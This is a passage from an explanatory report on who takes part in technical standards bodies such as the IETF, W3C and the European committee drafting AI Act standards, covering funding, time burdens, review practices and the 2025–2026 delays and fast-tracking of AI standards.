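Large companies can also appear in several national delegations. One anonymous expert described hearing people from seven countries voice similar opinions, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". A former consumer representative told the investigators about similar episodes.

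Most members do little of the work. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people followed the committee's work and at most five wrote the standards. A well-funded organisation or a hard-working small one can therefore have influence out of proportion to its numbers. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies and has no vote, leads the working group that writes the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC, a consumer organisation, has experts in all five working groups.

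### What it takes to be heard

Anyone may join the IETF, so researchers have looked for less formal obstacles. In *Loud Men Talking Loudly* (2023), Corinne Cath, an anthropologist who studied the organisation from the inside, found few women, abrasive arguments, and friendships that decided whose ideas got a hearing. Cath had also studied human rights advocates at the IETF, and found that many engineers were reluctant to treat the social effects of a protocol as their responsibility.

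The advocates did get a list of questions for protocol designers, which Cath and Niels ten Oever, another researcher, published in 2017 through the IETF's sister research organisation. The questions include whether a design makes censorship easier or excludes people with disabilities. Working groups don't have to use the list.

Time is also the largest burden of participating in W3C. The Do Not Track group's conference calls took almost 160 hours, or four working weeks, not counting time spent on its mailing list. A privacy group with three employees could not have followed a second dispute of that size. W3C charges non-profits lower fees than large companies, but this doesn't reduce the time required.

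Taking part in European committees also takes a lot of time. A non-profit's expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents. ETUC's representative, Natalia Giorgi, said that attending meetings and consolidating the unions' feedback was a full-time job. National standards bodies could make this easier, but 8 of the 14 countries that answered a survey in the European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024) had no contact person for small firms, societal groups or academics.

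### What the remedies have achieved

The EU has gone furthest in paying for participation. In an average year the Commission gives €1.65 million to Small Business Standards, €1.37 million to ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to ETUC. This money covers standards in every industry, from toys to lifts. ETUC's grant is slightly more than the price of one platinum seat at the Agentic AI Foundation.

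The four groups also have a right to give a formal opinion, as CEN-CENELEC (2024) explained in a training session for new committee officers. As an example of what this can lead to, ECOS cited in the same session a standard that, it said, now inspires all repair scores, which tell shoppers how easily a product can be repaired. Its slides also mention a conservative sector, difficult collaboration and important delays.

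The money has clearly helped the groups take part in work on AI standards. Three of the four are active in the committee, while ECOS mostly monitors it. Civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights, but they were judging their own work. The Commission acknowledges that the groups still struggle with long timetables, costs and a shortage of people who know how standards work. The groups also depend for much of their income on the Commission, which requests and approves the standards.

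Public comment costs less and reaches more people, but mainly those who respond as part of their job. When the Commission asked for views on revising its standards law in 2025, it received 200 contributions, most from business associations. ETUC (2025) called this "normal", since businesses do most standards work for other businesses, but insisted that others must be able to take part when a standard affects them. Comments on a draft standard also come late, after the committee has chosen its approach. The bank that spotted the split payments could get a daily limit added at that stage, but someone who thought agents should never pay without asking would be trying to reverse the whole design.

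W3C uses horizontal review to protect affected people who don't attend. Specialists in privacy, security, accessibility and the world's languages examine every group's drafts before W3C finishes them. One privacy specialist can protect millions of users this way, but only if the specialist notices the problem.

In 2012 a W3C draft allowed web pages to read a device's battery level without permission, on the grounds that this had minimal impact on privacy. Three years later, four researchers showed that a site could combine the level with the estimated time remaining to recognise a returning visitor within a short period, even if the visitor had deleted cookies. Mozilla removed the feature from web pages in 2017, but Chrome kept it. With WebMCP, reviewers at least raised the issue of accessibility while the design could still change.

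The last remedy is to pay independent experts. The EU has done this on a small scale through StandICT.eu, which gives grants to European specialists for work on international digital standards. The free-speech organisation Article 19 has trained and supported activists to attend bodies such as the IETF. There is little evidence on how much these schemes have changed the standards. They can fund a specialist for some months, whereas a company can keep the same engineer on a subject for ten years.

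### Does wider participation slow the work?

People who prefer small groups can also point to JTC 21, whose standards were due in August 2025. That April, CEN-CENELEC said the work would extend into 2026, according to Euronews (2025). The Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, so companies might have to comply before they had the standards meant to explain those requirements.

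Slides that the Council of the EU put online give several reasons for the delay. The standards were complex and the first of their kind, it took time to include different views, and many of the experts who had joined were new to drafting. The last two support the case for a smaller group. People who have never written a standard have to be taught by the same few people who do the writing.

On 30 September 2025 CEN and CENELEC's boards postponed new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, and in mid-October they asked the committee to set up a small drafting group to finish the six most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the group would consist of already active experts, and that the working groups would then see the drafts for information and final comments. If national bodies approved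 a draft at the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual final vote and would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next edition.

MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports that several key people involved opposed the move. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) also describes concerns among the working groups' experts, which the committee's chair tried to take into account in an implementation plan.

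The objectors had a good case. Choosing people who are already active favours organisations that can afford to be active. Postponing comments is worse for outsiders, since a disability group might find a serious mistake at the enquiry and still see it published in the standard. If the Commission accepted the text, companies using the standard would then be legally presumed to comply with the Act. CEN and CENELEC answered that the measures were exceptional and temporary, that they had consulted the four funded groups, and that the enquiry remained open to everyone.

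The quality management draft was the first to reach an enquiry after this decision. A working group had unanimously agreed on the text on 14 October, the day the boards' meeting began. The enquiry closed in late January 2026, and the draft failed because too few national bodies supported it and those that did represented too small a share of the population. The enquiry also produced 1,288 comments, and the committee set aside five days in London to go through the disputed ones.

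The working group's unanimity did not reflect opinion in the countries that had to approve the text, and a smaller group might have misjudged that opinion more badly. Industry is strong and civil society weak in the national bodies that rejected the text, so wider participation by consumers and unions probably did not cause the rejection. Nor did it cause the long dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, where the pressure came from large American companies.

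The Commission eventually cited the quality management standard in the EU's official journal, which it announced on 19 October 2026. It was the first AI standard to be cited there, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). By then the EU had amended the AI Act, which will now take full effect in 2028, as European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) notes in its latest update. People whom high-risk systems might harm will therefore wait longer for some of the Act's protection. A consumer group that asks for another round of comments also has to consider that a late standard can leave its members without protection in the meantime.

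On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time to write a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). It also proposed wider participation by small companies, a role for other standards organisations, and more use of technical specifications from outside the European system under defined conditions. Those conditions could matter a great deal for agent standards. If they let in an industry consortium's specification without requiring public comment or a place for consumers and workers, it could gain legal weight in Europe without passing through any of the remedies the EU has funded for years.
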